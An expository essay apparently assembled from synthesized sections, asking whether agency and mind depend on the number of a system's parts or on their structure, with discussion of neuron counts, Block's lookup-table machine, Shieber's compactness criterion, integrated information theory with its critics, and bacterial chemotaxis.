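# Structure or number of parts: what makes a system an agent or a mind

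## What is counted, and what structure means

Philosophers, biologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists all ask what makes something an agent or gives it a mind. Two broad families of answer appear in all of these fields. Number-based accounts hold that agency or mind depends on how many neurons, variables or parameters a system has, while structure-based accounts hold that it depends on how the system's parts are organised and act on one another. Agency here means the capacity to act towards goals, as a bird does when it flies to a branch, rather than merely being moved, like a leaf carried there by the wind.

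The human cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, has about 69 billion neurons, according to Herculano-Houzel's *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009). A worker honeybee's entire brain has about 810,000, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*. The cerebellum has some 85,000 times as many neurons, yet the bee leaves the hive, finds flowers and flies home again, and nobody supposes that a cerebellum on its own does anything like that.

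A cerebellum and a bee differ in much besides their wiring, because a cerebellum is one part of an animal and a bee is a whole animal, with a body, senses and needs. *Small but Mighty* argues that researchers underestimate the cerebellum, and points out that its outer regions expanded in evolution along with the parts of the cerebral cortex that people usually credit with human thought. So the comparison is evidence only against the claim that enough neurons make an agent, however they are arranged and whatever they belong to.

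### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron is an electrically active cell with a voltage across its membrane. Signals from other cells push that voltage towards or away from a threshold. When the voltage passes the threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief pulse that travels down a long fibre to the cell's synapses, the junctions where it releases chemicals that excite or inhibit the next cell. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, gives the human brain 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, or about 6,000 for a typical neuron. On those figures, an average neuron receives roughly 4,200 signals a second and fires once every 1.4 seconds.

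Even the simplest of these counts, the number of neurons in a human brain, is uncertain. The usual figure of 86 billion comes from the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that a sample this small narrows the average only to between 73 and 99 billion. A later count of five women's brains, using the same method, gave a range of about 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the gap.

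Nor can brain size stand in for a count. Barrett and Godfrey (2026), in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, broke down the brains of a solitary desert bee and counted the cell nuclei. Small males had larger optic lobes, relative to the rest of the brain, than large males did. But they had fewer cells in those lobes, about 570,000 against 750,000. (The method counts all brain cells, not just neurons.)

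Artificial neural networks took over the vocabulary of neurons and synapses and simplified what it referred to. *Where is Memory Information Stored in the Brain?* (2021) gives the basic formula for an artificial neuron:

y = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ

Each xᵢ is an input, each wᵢ is the weight by which the neuron multiplies that input, and y is the sum of the products. Most networks then apply a nonlinear function to y. With inputs of 1, 0 and 1 and weights of 0.5, 2 and −0.3, the sum is 0.2. The inputs are variables, which change as the system runs. The weights are parameters, which determine how inputs become outputs. Training sets the weights, and they then stay fixed in ordinary use.

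A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a system's state can vary. Three lamps that switch independently have three degrees of freedom and eight possible states. If the third lamp always copies the first, the system still has three variables but only two degrees of freedom and four possible states. Adding a part therefore does not always add a degree of freedom, because that depends on how the parts constrain one another. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used degrees of freedom in his account of free will.

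The same quantity can be a parameter in one system and a degree of freedom in another. *Bayesian Mechanics of Synaptic Learning under the Free Energy Principle* (2024) models a single synapse with an incoming signal s, a response μ and a connection strength w. The strength changes in proportion to the product of s and μ, a version of the old rule that connections between cells that are active together grow stronger. So w is a degree of freedom in the model, like s and μ, whereas it would be a fixed parameter in an artificial network. Connection strengths are likewise degrees of freedom in a brain that learns while it acts.

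Similar estimates of precision are not enough to justify counting one synapse as one weight. Synapses are estimated to have about 26 distinguishable levels, or 4.7 bits each, and engineers can compress a model's weights to 4 bits. But Olin-Ammentorp notes that the 4.7 bits describe only the shape of the spine, the small knob on which the receiving cell picks up the signal. The figure leaves out how likely the synapse is to release its chemicals and what chemical gradients surround it, both of which can affect what the synapse does and how it learns.

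The mismatch is larger for whole neurons. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) describes training artificial networks to reproduce the output of one neuron from the cerebral cortex, spike by spike and to the millisecond. This took a network of five to eight layers. Without one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, a much simpler network with a single hidden layer was enough. Much of the complexity therefore came from the way these receptors interact with the cell's branching shape. The neuron was a detailed simulation, not a living cell, and a different type of network might need fewer layers. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat a biological neuron and an artificial one as the same unit. Comparing a language model's parameters with a brain's neurons is even less exact, because it matches connection strengths with cells.

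A raw neuron count is also a poor measure of speed. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that examined neuron counts as a guide to how much weight animals' welfare should get, notes that how much a brain can compute in a given time also depends on factors such as the number of connections, the distance between neurons, how fast signals travel and how long a neuron must wait before it can fire again. Some of these factors favour small brains.

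### Agency, free will, intelligence and consciousness

Philosophers have tended to model agency on deliberate human action. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that this makes it hard to say anything positive about more elementary forms. Someone who starts with a person deciding to change jobs will probably describe a bacterium only by what it lacks.

Free will is a more demanding notion than agency. It is the kind of control over one's choices that would make them one's own, though accounts differ on what it requires. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, regard being an agent as necessary but not sufficient for free will. Roughly, an agent acts for its own reasons, and free will also requires the ability to reason about those reasons. Their eight criteria for an agent include keeping itself physically distinct from its surroundings, starting activity from within,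 and working as an integrated whole. A system can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and none of them is a count of the system's parts.

Intelligence is, loosely, how well a system learns and solves problems. Consciousness has at least two common meanings, which Perera Molligoda Arachchige, Svet and Svet (2026) distinguish in *Consciousness in the Brain*. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt quality of experience, such as what it is like to see red or be in pain. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, voluntary action and report.

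A system can have one of these capacities without another, or at least seem to. A person who is dreaming has experiences while doing very little. A chess program's ability to beat any human player doesn't show whether it has goals of its own. Rethink Priorities points out that an animal's intelligence could conceivably increase without any change in how intensely it feels.

A criterion for one of the four therefore need not work for another. For example, *An information integration theory of consciousness* reports that damage to the cerebellum, or even its removal, has little direct effect on conscious experience, and attributes this to how the cerebellum's connections are organised. This does not show that the cerebellum contributes little to intelligence, and it bears on agency only if some further argument connects agency to consciousness.

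### Three things called structure

"Structure" is no more precise than "size". It can refer to a system's input-output behaviour, the computation it performs, or its physical causal structure, and anyone proposing a structure-based account has to specify which they mean.

Two people can add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 in different ways. One keeps a running total and makes 99 additions. The other multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050, and they would also agree for any other upper limit, so their input-output behaviour is the same. But they perform different computations, because their steps differ. A computer chip that keeps a running total performs the first person's computation, but it does so through transistors switching one another on and off. Its physical causal structure, meaning which parts would change which others if someone intervened on them, is therefore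 very different from that of a person with a pencil.

Likewise, the artificial network that Beniaguev describes reproduces the timing of the simulated neuron's firing but has no branches or receptors. On most digital hardware, as Olin-Ammentorp explains, an artificial neuron is a set of instructions that a processor carries out rather than a physical object, so the network's layers are not physical layers either. A diagram of the network therefore shows the computation, and one would have to look at the chip to find the causal structure.

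Theories of mind and agency disagree over which of these matters. Global neuronal workspace theory ties consciousness to a function, broadcasting information across the brain, which quite different hardware could in principle perform. Integrated information theory ties it to physical causal structure. Its measure, Φ, expresses how much of a system's causal power over itself is lost when the system is divided into parts. Experiments have not settled the question; Perera Molligoda Arachchige and colleagues describe a 2025 study of 256 people that tested the two theories against each other and challenged key predictions of both.

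*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that an explanation of agency has to supply causal mechanisms, which an analysis of information structure cannot reveal by itself. *A Matter of Time* (2026) sets a stronger requirement. It argues that open-ended agency takes more than updating probabilities on a fixed map of which variables depend on which, including the ability to change what the variables are. The paper adds that a simulation of such an organisation is not yet an agent, which anyone who thinks the right computation is enough for agency will reject. It also concedes that it has not shown how to build the organisation it describes.

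### Feed-forward and recurrent wiring

The difference between feed-forward and recurrent systems comes up in nearly every theory of mind that rejects counting parts. A feed-forward system passes signals one way, from input to output. In a recurrent system, later stages also send signals back to earlier ones.

Three units, A, B and C, are enough to show the effect. Each switches on for one time step if any unit that connects to it was on in the previous step, and A also switches on when a pulse arrives from outside. In the feed-forward version, A connects to B and C, and B connects to C. In the recurrent version, A connects to B, B to C, and C back to A. Both versions have three units and three connections. A single pulse arrives at step 1.

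| Time step | Feed-forward: units on | Recurrent: units on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | B and C | B |
| 3 | C | C |
| 4 | none | A |
| 5 | none | B |
| 6 | none | C |

The feed-forward version is silent by step 4, and from then on its state is the same as if the pulse had never come. In the recurrent version, the pulse goes round indefinitely, so the state at step 100 still depends on what happened at step 1. This gives the system a rudimentary memory. The two versions also respond differently to intervention. Switching C on by hand in the feed-forward version has no effect on A or B, but in the recurrent version it turns on A, then B, then C again. Every unit in the recurrent version can affect itself and every other unit.

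The return connection in this loop excites its target, whereas an inhibitory one would damp the activity. According to *Specific mechanisms linking network information processing to the generation of qualia*, feedback in the cerebellum is only inhibitory, and local circuits there cannot sustain activity after an input. Whether sustained feedback is related to experience is a separate question. According to recurrent processing theory, it is, at least within the sensory areas of the cortex, and the first one-way sweep of signals through those areas is unconscious.

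### What a count can do

People who appeal to numbers often make different claims. The strongest is that having more neurons is having more mind, just as having more coins is having more money. A weaker claim is that a capacity needs some minimum number of parts. Rethink Priorities accepts this for pain, which seems to require a representation of the body, a way to register intensity and a link to behaviour, all of which take neurons. A count can also be a rough indicator of intelligence or another capacity, because it tends to rise with the capacity even though it isn't what the capacity consists of.

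Hardly anyone argues that the number of parts alone makes a system a mind. Herculano-Houzel, whose work is the leading case for neuron number, argues that absolute numbers of neurons explain cognitive differences between species better than brain size or the ratio of brain to body. Her reason is that neurons combine through their synapses, so abilities might grow much faster than the number of neurons and perhaps jump at certain thresholds. She also allows that particular anatomical arrangements may matter, and warns against applying the relationship to differences between individual people.

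Most current disputes are about minimum capacity and indicators. Rethink Priorities would keep neuron counts as one indicator among several, and cites bees as a reason not to rely on counts alone. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* goes further. It says there is only ambiguous evidence that raw counts make an outstanding contribution to cognitive performance, even in primates, the most studied group.

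A claim that a certain number of neurons is enough for agency fails if even one system has that many neurons and no agency, and a claim that agency needs at least a certain number fails if even one agent has fewer. A claim that neuron count is only an indicator of agency is harder to refute, because a tendency can have exceptions. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times the human total. This is awkward for anyone who ranks animals' intelligence by total neuron count, but 97.5% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, so a defender can choose to count only the cortex. Counterexamples also threaten accounts based on structure. Anyone who claims that recurrent wiring is enough for a mind has to account for the three units above.

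A counterexample also needs a judgment that does not come from the account being tested. Someone who measures agency by neuron count could conclude that the cerebellum is a greater agent than the bee, and the counts alone would not refute this. The objection has to rest on what the two can be observed to do, or on an independent view of what acting involves.

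## A lookup table and a four-gate circuit: same behaviour, different structure

Observing behaviour cannot show whether two systems that do exactly the same things differ mentally. Philosophers and neuroscientists have designed pairs of systems that behave identically but produce that behaviour in different ways. One well-known case, a giant table of conversations, is about intelligence. Another, a circuit of four logic gates, is about consciousness. Neither is directly about agency, but both affect how much anyone can infer from counting a system's parts.

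### Block's machine

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested asking whether a machine could pass for a human in typed conversation, instead of whether machines can think. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), turned this test into the best behaviour-only definition of intelligence he could find: the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He also described a machine that meets this definition but, in his view, has no intelligence.

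A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keeps those in which one party's replies all make sense. The team might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would, to give the replies a consistent personality. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second line. After the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. A more compact version arranges the conversations as a branching tree, with one prepared reply to each thing the judge might say.

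Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is good at chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

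Block's account is modest for a structure-based one. It concerns the computation, not the wiring or the material, and it rules out at least one way of producing replies without specifying which ways are good enough for intelligence. Block allows that Martians who behaved like us might think by quite different steps and still be intelligent. He also admits that he can't say much about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacks.

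The machine would be enormous. If the keyboard has 30 characters and the judge presses 100 keys, enough for one longish sentence, the judge could type 30¹⁰⁰ different strings, or about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷, and the table must contain a reply to each. That is about 5 × 10¹³² entries for every synapse in a human brain, even at the higher estimate of 10¹⁵ synapses. For an hour's conversation, Block estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. Yet the tree version uses almost none of its entries in producing a reply, because it follows one branch per keystroke and so answers a 100-key string in 100 steps. If intelligence were measured by the number of stored values, this machine would rank above any person.

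McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, rejects Block's argument, while reporting that almost everyone who hears it accepts it. Programmers often speed up a program by working out its results in advance and storing them. If someone had a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it, step by step, into a table of everything it would ever say, so nobody would have to make up the replies. McDermott argues that anyone who would credit the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too, since the table is just an optimised version of the same program.

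This weakens the comparison with the chess cheat, because there may be no other mind whose intelligence the table is passing on. But it doesn't show that looking up an entry involves thought. If the original program thought, one could equally say that its thinking happened while the conversion procedure worked out the entries, and that the table only stores the results.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* also objects to Block's argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. It accepts that his machine is unintelligent but attributes this to the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, the machine and a person behave differently, so Block's example is not a case of the same behaviour with different structures.

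### Compactness as evidence

The most common objection to the table is that it could not exist. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Turing's remarks in a 1952 broadcast suggest that he might have made a similar objection, based on the practical limits of storage. Block answers that this doesn't matter, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which has to give the right result for any logically possible machine, even one that nobody could build.

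Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants this but argues that passing the test might still be extremely good evidence of intelligence, even if it doesn't define it, provided that the test rules out memorisation. The argument has a statistical part and a physical part.

The statistical part resembles estimating how much of a dartboard is red by throwing darts at it at random. Suppose a machine replies sensibly in at least three quarters of k randomly chosen conversations. If it could manage only half of all possible conversations, the probability of this result would be less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A modest sample therefore supports a conclusion about a vast number of untested conversations.

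A machine that relies on memory must store replies for all of those conversations, and the number of conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber sets a deliberately generous ceiling of 10²⁰⁰ bits on the storage capacity of the observable universe. English carries about one bit per character, so a conversation of around 670 characters, or 140 words, is enough to exceed the ceiling, and takes less than a minute to speak. (The figure of 30¹⁰⁰ is reached sooner because it includes every string of gibberish that a judge might type.) Even if the ceiling were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, 800 words would exceed it. Block had speculated that infinitely divisible matter might hold his tapes in a space the size of a head, but Shieber points out that the holographic principle in modern physics limits the information in a region however finely its matter divides.

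So any real machine that passes a test of more than a few minutes must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Shieber calls the resulting criterion the compact conception of intelligence. Under this criterion, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

Addition shows why compactness might matter. A table of the sums of all pairs of 20-digit numbers has 10⁴⁰ entries. A schoolchild can get the same answers from 100 facts about single digits and a rule for carrying. The short method works only because it uses a pattern in how numbers combine, whereas the table would work just as well if the answers followed no pattern.

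The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes the same line of thought about conversation. To explain how a compact program could converse convincingly for an hour, one would have to suppose that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson notes the strange implication that, of two programs with identical behaviour, one would be sentient and the other would not be, because it was exponentially larger. He finds the idea very interesting but is reluctant to endorse it as a criterion of sentience.

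On this view, if two systems can do the same things, the one with more parameters gives weaker evidence of intelligence, because it has more room for memorised answers. The criterion rules out exponential growth in size but sets no absolute limit. A brain has many synapses, but few compared with the number of conversations its owner could hold. Small size alone doesn't make a system intelligent either, since a thermostat is compact but can't hold a conversation.

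Block raises two objections to conditions of this sort. First, human thought might rely on methods that grow exponentially but work for as long as people need them to, so a strict version of the criterion would exclude us. Second, some compact machines might still lack intelligence. Block imagines a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. It solves the same equations over and over, so a longer conversation doesn't require an exponentially larger machine. Block believes the computer would only be calculating particle trajectories, not thinking.

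Fewer people are likely to share that judgment than the one about the table. According to Shieber, Block later said that a similar claim, about a robot run by a simulation of someone's psychology, went too far. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and leaves open whether another argument shows that passing the test is not enough. The particle computer is a good place to look for one because it has the right behaviour without a giant table. Anyone who still denies that it has a mind has to point to some other difference, perhaps in the physical connections between its parts.

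### How integrated information theory works

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) is the most detailed attempt to do this for consciousness. It starts from features that its proponents say every experience has, such as unity. *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2014) gives the example of seeing the word "HONEYMOON", which is not the same as having one experience of "HONEY" and a separate one of "MOON". IIT then looks for a physical counterpart of each feature. To have the causal counterpart of unity, a system as a whole must constrain its own past and future states in a way that its parts, taken separately, do not.

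The calculation is easiest to follow with two units, A and B, each either on or off. At every time step, each unit copies the other's previous state.

The first step is to write down the transition probabilities, which give the probability of each next state for each present state. Finding them requires putting the system into every possible state and seeing what follows, not just watching it run. The second step is to cut the system, in this case by removing the connection from B to A and giving A a coin toss in place of B's signal.

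| State now (A, B) | Next state, intact | Next state, after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| off, off | off, off | off, off or on, off |
| on, off | off, on | off, on or on, on |
| off, on | on, off | off, off or on, off |
| on, on | on, on | off, on or on, on |

In the intact system each next state is certain. After the cut, each of the two possibilities has a probability of ½.

The third step measures what the cut has destroyed. If p is the probability that the intact system gives to its next state, and q is the probability that the cut system gives to the same state, a simplified version of the measure is:

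loss = p × log₂(p / q)

With p = 1 and q = ½, the loss is 1 bit. The full theory also calculates the loss for the state's causes and takes the smaller of the two values. It repeats this for every possible cut and selects the one with the smallest loss, after adjusting for the number of connections each cut severs. The loss from that cut is the system's integrated information, which proponents write as φₛ.

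In a one-way chain, A connects to B but B does not connect back. A takes its state from a coin toss, and B copies A. A cut from B to A removes nothing, so p and q are equal and the logarithm of their ratio is 0. Since φₛ is the loss at the weakest cut, a single cut that loses nothing makes it zero. Even a one-way chain of a million units has a φₛ of zero.

The last step compares overlapping groups of units. Suppose a third unit, C, copies B but sends nothing back. A, B and C together have a φₛ of zero, because cutting C's output to the others changes nothing. A and B on their own still lose 1 bit when cut. According to IIT, only the group with the highest value, called a complex, exists as a conscious whole. So C is not part of the complex, even though it responds to everything B does.

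φₛ identifies the complex, while Φ measures how much causal structure the complex has. To calculate Φ, one works out which causes and effects each subset of units specifies and how these overlap, then adds up the values. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022), an essay that applies the theory to free will, describes Φ in this way. According to IIT, this causal structure accounts for both what the experience is like and how much of it there is.

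This takes a great deal of computation because the number of states doubles with each added on-off unit. Ten units have 1,024 states, and 117 have more than 10³⁵. Nobody can do the full calculation for a brain. Showing that the result is zero is easier, since it takes only one cut that changes nothing.

### Four gates and 117 gates

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), the current statement of the theory, describes three circuits that count coins. Each has three units and eight states, and all three give the same outputs for the same inputs, but their units interact in different ways. The theory assigns the circuits different values, and neither their behaviour nor their number of units can explain the difference. In one circuit, unit A sends signals to B and C and gets nothing back, so the circuit's φₛ as a whole is zero and it splits into two smaller complexes.

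In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) compare a circuit with a computer that simulates it. The circuit, PQRS, has four logic gates, simple devices whose output depends on which of their inputs are on. The computer has 117 gates and, like an ordinary computer, stores a program and follows it. It reproduces the behaviour of PQRS completely. According to IIT, PQRS forms a single complex, but the computer as a whole has a φ of zero, despite having about 29 times as many gates. Findlay and colleagues also show that this result does not depend on what the simulated system does. By the theory's reasoning, a computer could simulate human behaviour, and perhaps even the neurons in a human brain, without having human experience.

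This comparison clearly illustrates what the theory implies, but it isn't evidence that the theory is true. Nobody has any independent reason to think that PQRS is conscious. Someone who thought that consciousness depended on the number of gates could make the same comparison and conclude that the computer has the stronger claim to consciousness.

Tononi and Koch conclude from the theory that a conventional digital computer would experience next to nothing, even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain. Computers are not strictly feed-forward, as Albantakis and Tononi (2021) acknowledge in *What we are is more than what we do*. But each transistor depends on only a few others, and a computer's modules influence one another little compared with regions of the cortex. Albantakis and Tononi therefore think a computer would likely divide into many tiny complexes, whatever software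 it runs. They infer this from how engineers build computers, because the full calculation is infeasible here too.

Albantakis and Tononi would accept an artificial brain as conscious if its physical parts had the same kind of causal structure as a natural one, so the objection is to an architecture rather than to silicon. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 objections to digital consciousness by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm or its physical implementation, and puts this one in the last group. Block's objection to his lookup table would belong in the algorithm group, so rewriting the software could answer it without the change of hardware that IIT requires.

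Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this verdict has consequences even its supporters would find hard to accept. Suppose tiny machines replace Tononi's neurons one at a time, passing their signals to an outside computer that does the neurons' work. His behaviour stays the same, but his Φ falls to almost zero. The resulting Twin Tononi still insists that he is conscious and still defends IIT. Now suppose someone offers the original Tononi $10,000 to go through the procedure, be tortured while in the digital state, have the memory erased and then return to his biological brain. If the theory is right, he would earn the money without anyone feeling pain, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept the offer.

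A supporter could refuse the money because the theory might be wrong, so the refusal proves little. Shanahan's point about self-knowledge is harder to answer. IIT begins from each person's certainty of being conscious. But Tononi doesn't check his Φ before announcing that he is certain, and his twin would make the same announcement through an equivalent chain of causes. If the twin's certainty is worthless, it is unclear why Tononi's is any better. Tononi can reply that his certainty consists in having the experience, not in announcing it. That reply is consistent, but the twin would give it in the same words, so it doesn't help Tononi answer him.

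### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues questioned whether any experiment could support IIT. Their unfolding argument, the most influential criticism of the theory, relies on the fact that one can replace a recurrent network with a feed-forward network that behaves identically for any fixed length of time.

Six copies of the three units, arranged in layers, can reproduce six time steps of the earlier loop of A, B and C. A in the first layer connects to B in the second, B in the second connects to C in the third, C in the third to A in the fourth, and so on. A pulse moves through the layers exactly as it went round the loop, but it never returns to a unit it has already visited. This unfolded version needs 18 units for six steps and 300 for a hundred. Its outputs are the same as the loop's, but its φₛ is zero.

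Scientists learn what people experience mainly from what people say and do, such as pressing a button when they see a flash. A person and an unfolded version of that person would press the same buttons and give the same descriptions, but according to IIT, only the original person has experiences. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are false if we trust both sets of reports and scientifically untestable if we don't.

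The compactness criterion can distinguish a system that works out its replies from one that has memorised them, but it can't distinguish a loop from a long one-way chain that performs the same operations. Unfolding a looped network produces such a chain, which grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than exponentially, so Shieber's condition does not exclude it.

Albantakis and Tononi accept the technical premise. They cite a 1960s theorem by Krohn and Rhodes as showing that a system without feedback can in general perform any computation, though not always practically. They take this as a reason to stop treating behaviour as what needs explaining, since systems that behave alike can differ in what they are, and they think consciousness depends on what a system is. They would support the theory by showing that the causal structure of a human brain can account for every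 aspect of human experience, and then extend it to other systems as the best explanation available. Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues likewise replied in 2019 that the unfolding argument presupposes a functionalist or behaviourist approach to consciousness.

This reply has some force. Everyone who has taken part in a consciousness experiment so far has had a recurrent brain. The possibility of an unfolded person doesn't make their reports unreliable, just as the possibility of Block's table doesn't make it unreasonable to think that one's neighbours are intelligent. Anyone who agrees with Block about the table has already given up the idea that identical behaviour guarantees identical minds. But the reply works less well when the theory is applied to computers and circuits than when it is applied to human brains, because only the theory itself distinguishes the computers and circuits that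 have experiences from those that don't.

*Falsification and consciousness* (2020) argues that this problem affects many theories of consciousness besides IIT. If a theory predicts experience from a system's internal workings, while experimenters infer experience from its reports, one can always change the workings without changing the reports, and the prediction will then conflict with the inference. If a theory instead ties experience strictly to reports, the two can never conflict, so nothing could prove the theory wrong.

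*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) presents a version more specific to IIT. It constructs pairs of systems that are the same size and go through corresponding sequences of states. This rules out size as the important difference, which it might seem to be when an unfolded network is much larger than the original. The two systems in a pair differ mathematically only in which pattern of ons and offs stands for which state, yet one has a positive Φ and the other has a Φ of zero. Supporters of IIT can answer that changing the patterns changes which physical unit affects which, and that this is exactly what matters according to the theory. Critics will ask why experience should depend on which unit affects which.

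### Simulated consciousness

Some recent work looks for a position between judging by behaviour alone and requiring particular hardware. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) start with the familiar remark that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. They reply that this can't settle whether a simulation could be conscious until someone says what consciousness is. If it is a chemical process, a simulation may well lack it, but if it is a pattern of cause and effect, a computer might have the pattern and not merely describe it.

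In earlier work, Kanai and Ma had defined the state of a system by everything it would do from then on. For a system in state x that then receives a sequence of inputs w, the definition is:

b(x, w) = o(δ*(x, w))

Here δ* gives the state the system reaches after those inputs, and o gives its output in that state. Two states count as the same if b is the same for every possible sequence of inputs. The definition doesn't depend on how an observer labels the states. But it treats a recurrent network, its unfolded version and a complete lookup table as equivalent, because they all give the same outputs. Kanai and Ma now regard this as a defect.

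Their remedy is to include interventions inside the system. Besides asking what comes out when someone types a question, one has to ask what would change, inside and at the output, if someone altered a particular internal part. Block's table would do badly here. Changing one entry affects only one reply at one point in one conversation. In a person, changing a single belief, such as whether a friend is still alive, would alter what they said in many conversations and how they felt during them.

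Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends on this kind of internal organisation, then any system with the same organisation is conscious in the same way, even one that people call a simulation. They don't claim that existing computers have this organisation, but they think anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious should have to identify the relevant structure it lacks.

Findlay and colleagues can meet that demand, because they identify the missing structure as causal integration among the physical gates. The level at which to look for that structure is still disputed. A simulation of PQRS has memory locations that stand for P, Q, R and S, and changing the one for P later affects the others. If such dependencies are real causal features of the machine, the simulation may have the organisation that matters. Under IIT they don't count, because the gates that produce them are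 not integrated with one another. Measuring Φ can't settle the dispute, because the dispute is about what to measure.

### The grid, and the return of size

IIT implies that some very capable machines are not conscious and that some systems that do hardly anything are. On his blog in 2014, Aaronson showed that a device built to carry out certain simple mathematical operations, of the kind used in error-correcting codes, would have an enormous Φ. The discussion that followed settled on an even simpler example, a flat grid of identical XOR gates, each connected to its neighbours. An XOR gate with two inputs switches on when exactly one of them is on.

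Φ grows with the size of the grid because of how the theory defines the weakest cut. In the version Aaronson examined, the calculation allows for the size of the pieces, so slicing off one corner gate does not count as the weakest cut. The weakest cut instead runs roughly down the middle. In a grid with n rows, that cut severs connections in every row, so the loss grows roughly in proportion to n. Doubling the length of each side takes four times as many gates and gives about twice the Φ. Since Φ keeps growing with the grid, a large enough grid would have a higher Φ than any human brain.

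Aaronson took this as a refutation. He argued that a theory has to get the clear cases right before we can use it to judge hard ones, such as fish or comatose patients, and that a grid of XOR gates is about as clear a case as any of something less conscious than a person.

Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious and told Aaronson to stare at a blank wall. Someone who does this is thinking about little and doing nothing, but still experiences a wide expanse in which every spot lies next to others and inside larger regions. Albantakis and Tononi make a similar point about a screen with a single dot on it. A camera can find the dot and fix on it as well as a person can, but the person also sees the space around it. Parts of the visual cortex are arranged like a grid, and according to IIT, that kind of structure could account for the experience of space. So Tononi answers that a grid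 might have this sort of experience without being at all intelligent.

The blank wall example shows that an experience can be rich without involving much thought, but not that a grid has one. The person looking at the wall is a human being who can describe the experience afterwards, while nobody can get a report from the grid. Tononi is right that intuitions about unfamiliar systems may be unreliable. But if intuition can't count against the theory and there are no reports, the verdict on the grid rests entirely on extending a theory from human brains to something very unlike them.

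The exchange also shows that a supporter of IIT can't hold that the number of parts is irrelevant to consciousness, although the theory had seemed to imply this. With the right kind of wiring, adding units raises Φ without limit, and in the grid the extra units don't have to do anything new. The theory does reject the claim that some number of parts is enough however they are arranged. A million units in a one-way chain have a Φ of zero, and the 117-gate system has a lower Φ than the four-gate circuit. The theory explains the cerebellum along the same lines.

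Under the compactness measure, using more parameters to produce the same range of behaviour weakens the evidence of intelligence, whereas under Φ, adding units with the same pattern of feedback increases the supposed amount of consciousness. Neither measure was designed to detect agency. The grid has no state that it acts to reach or maintain, whatever its size.

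## A thermostat and a bacterium: the least that agency requires

A thermostat, unlike the grid of XOR gates, has a state that it acts to maintain. It switches the heater on when the room gets too cold and off when the room is warm enough. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards food, so its behaviour also tends to produce a particular result. Neither has any neurons, so an account that ties agency to the number of neurons has to exclude both. Yet biologists often call bacteria agents, while the thermostat is a stock example of something that only looks like one.

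### How *E. coli* finds food

An *E. coli* cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella, each with a motor at its base. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line. This run typically lasts about a second. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, largely random direction.

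The cell cannot steer towards food, but it can delay tumbling while conditions are improving. Suppose it swims back and forth along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last on average 1.5 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it. With one average run each way, it gains 30 micrometres and loses 20, so after 2.5 seconds it is 10 micrometres closer.

This only works if the cell can detect an improvement. It is too short to compare concentrations at its two ends reliably, so it compares the current concentration with that of a few seconds ago. Experimenters can show this by suddenly mixing bacteria into a liquid with a higher, uniform concentration of an attractant. The cells stop tumbling for a while, as they do when swimming towards a source, even though no direction leads to more of the attractant.

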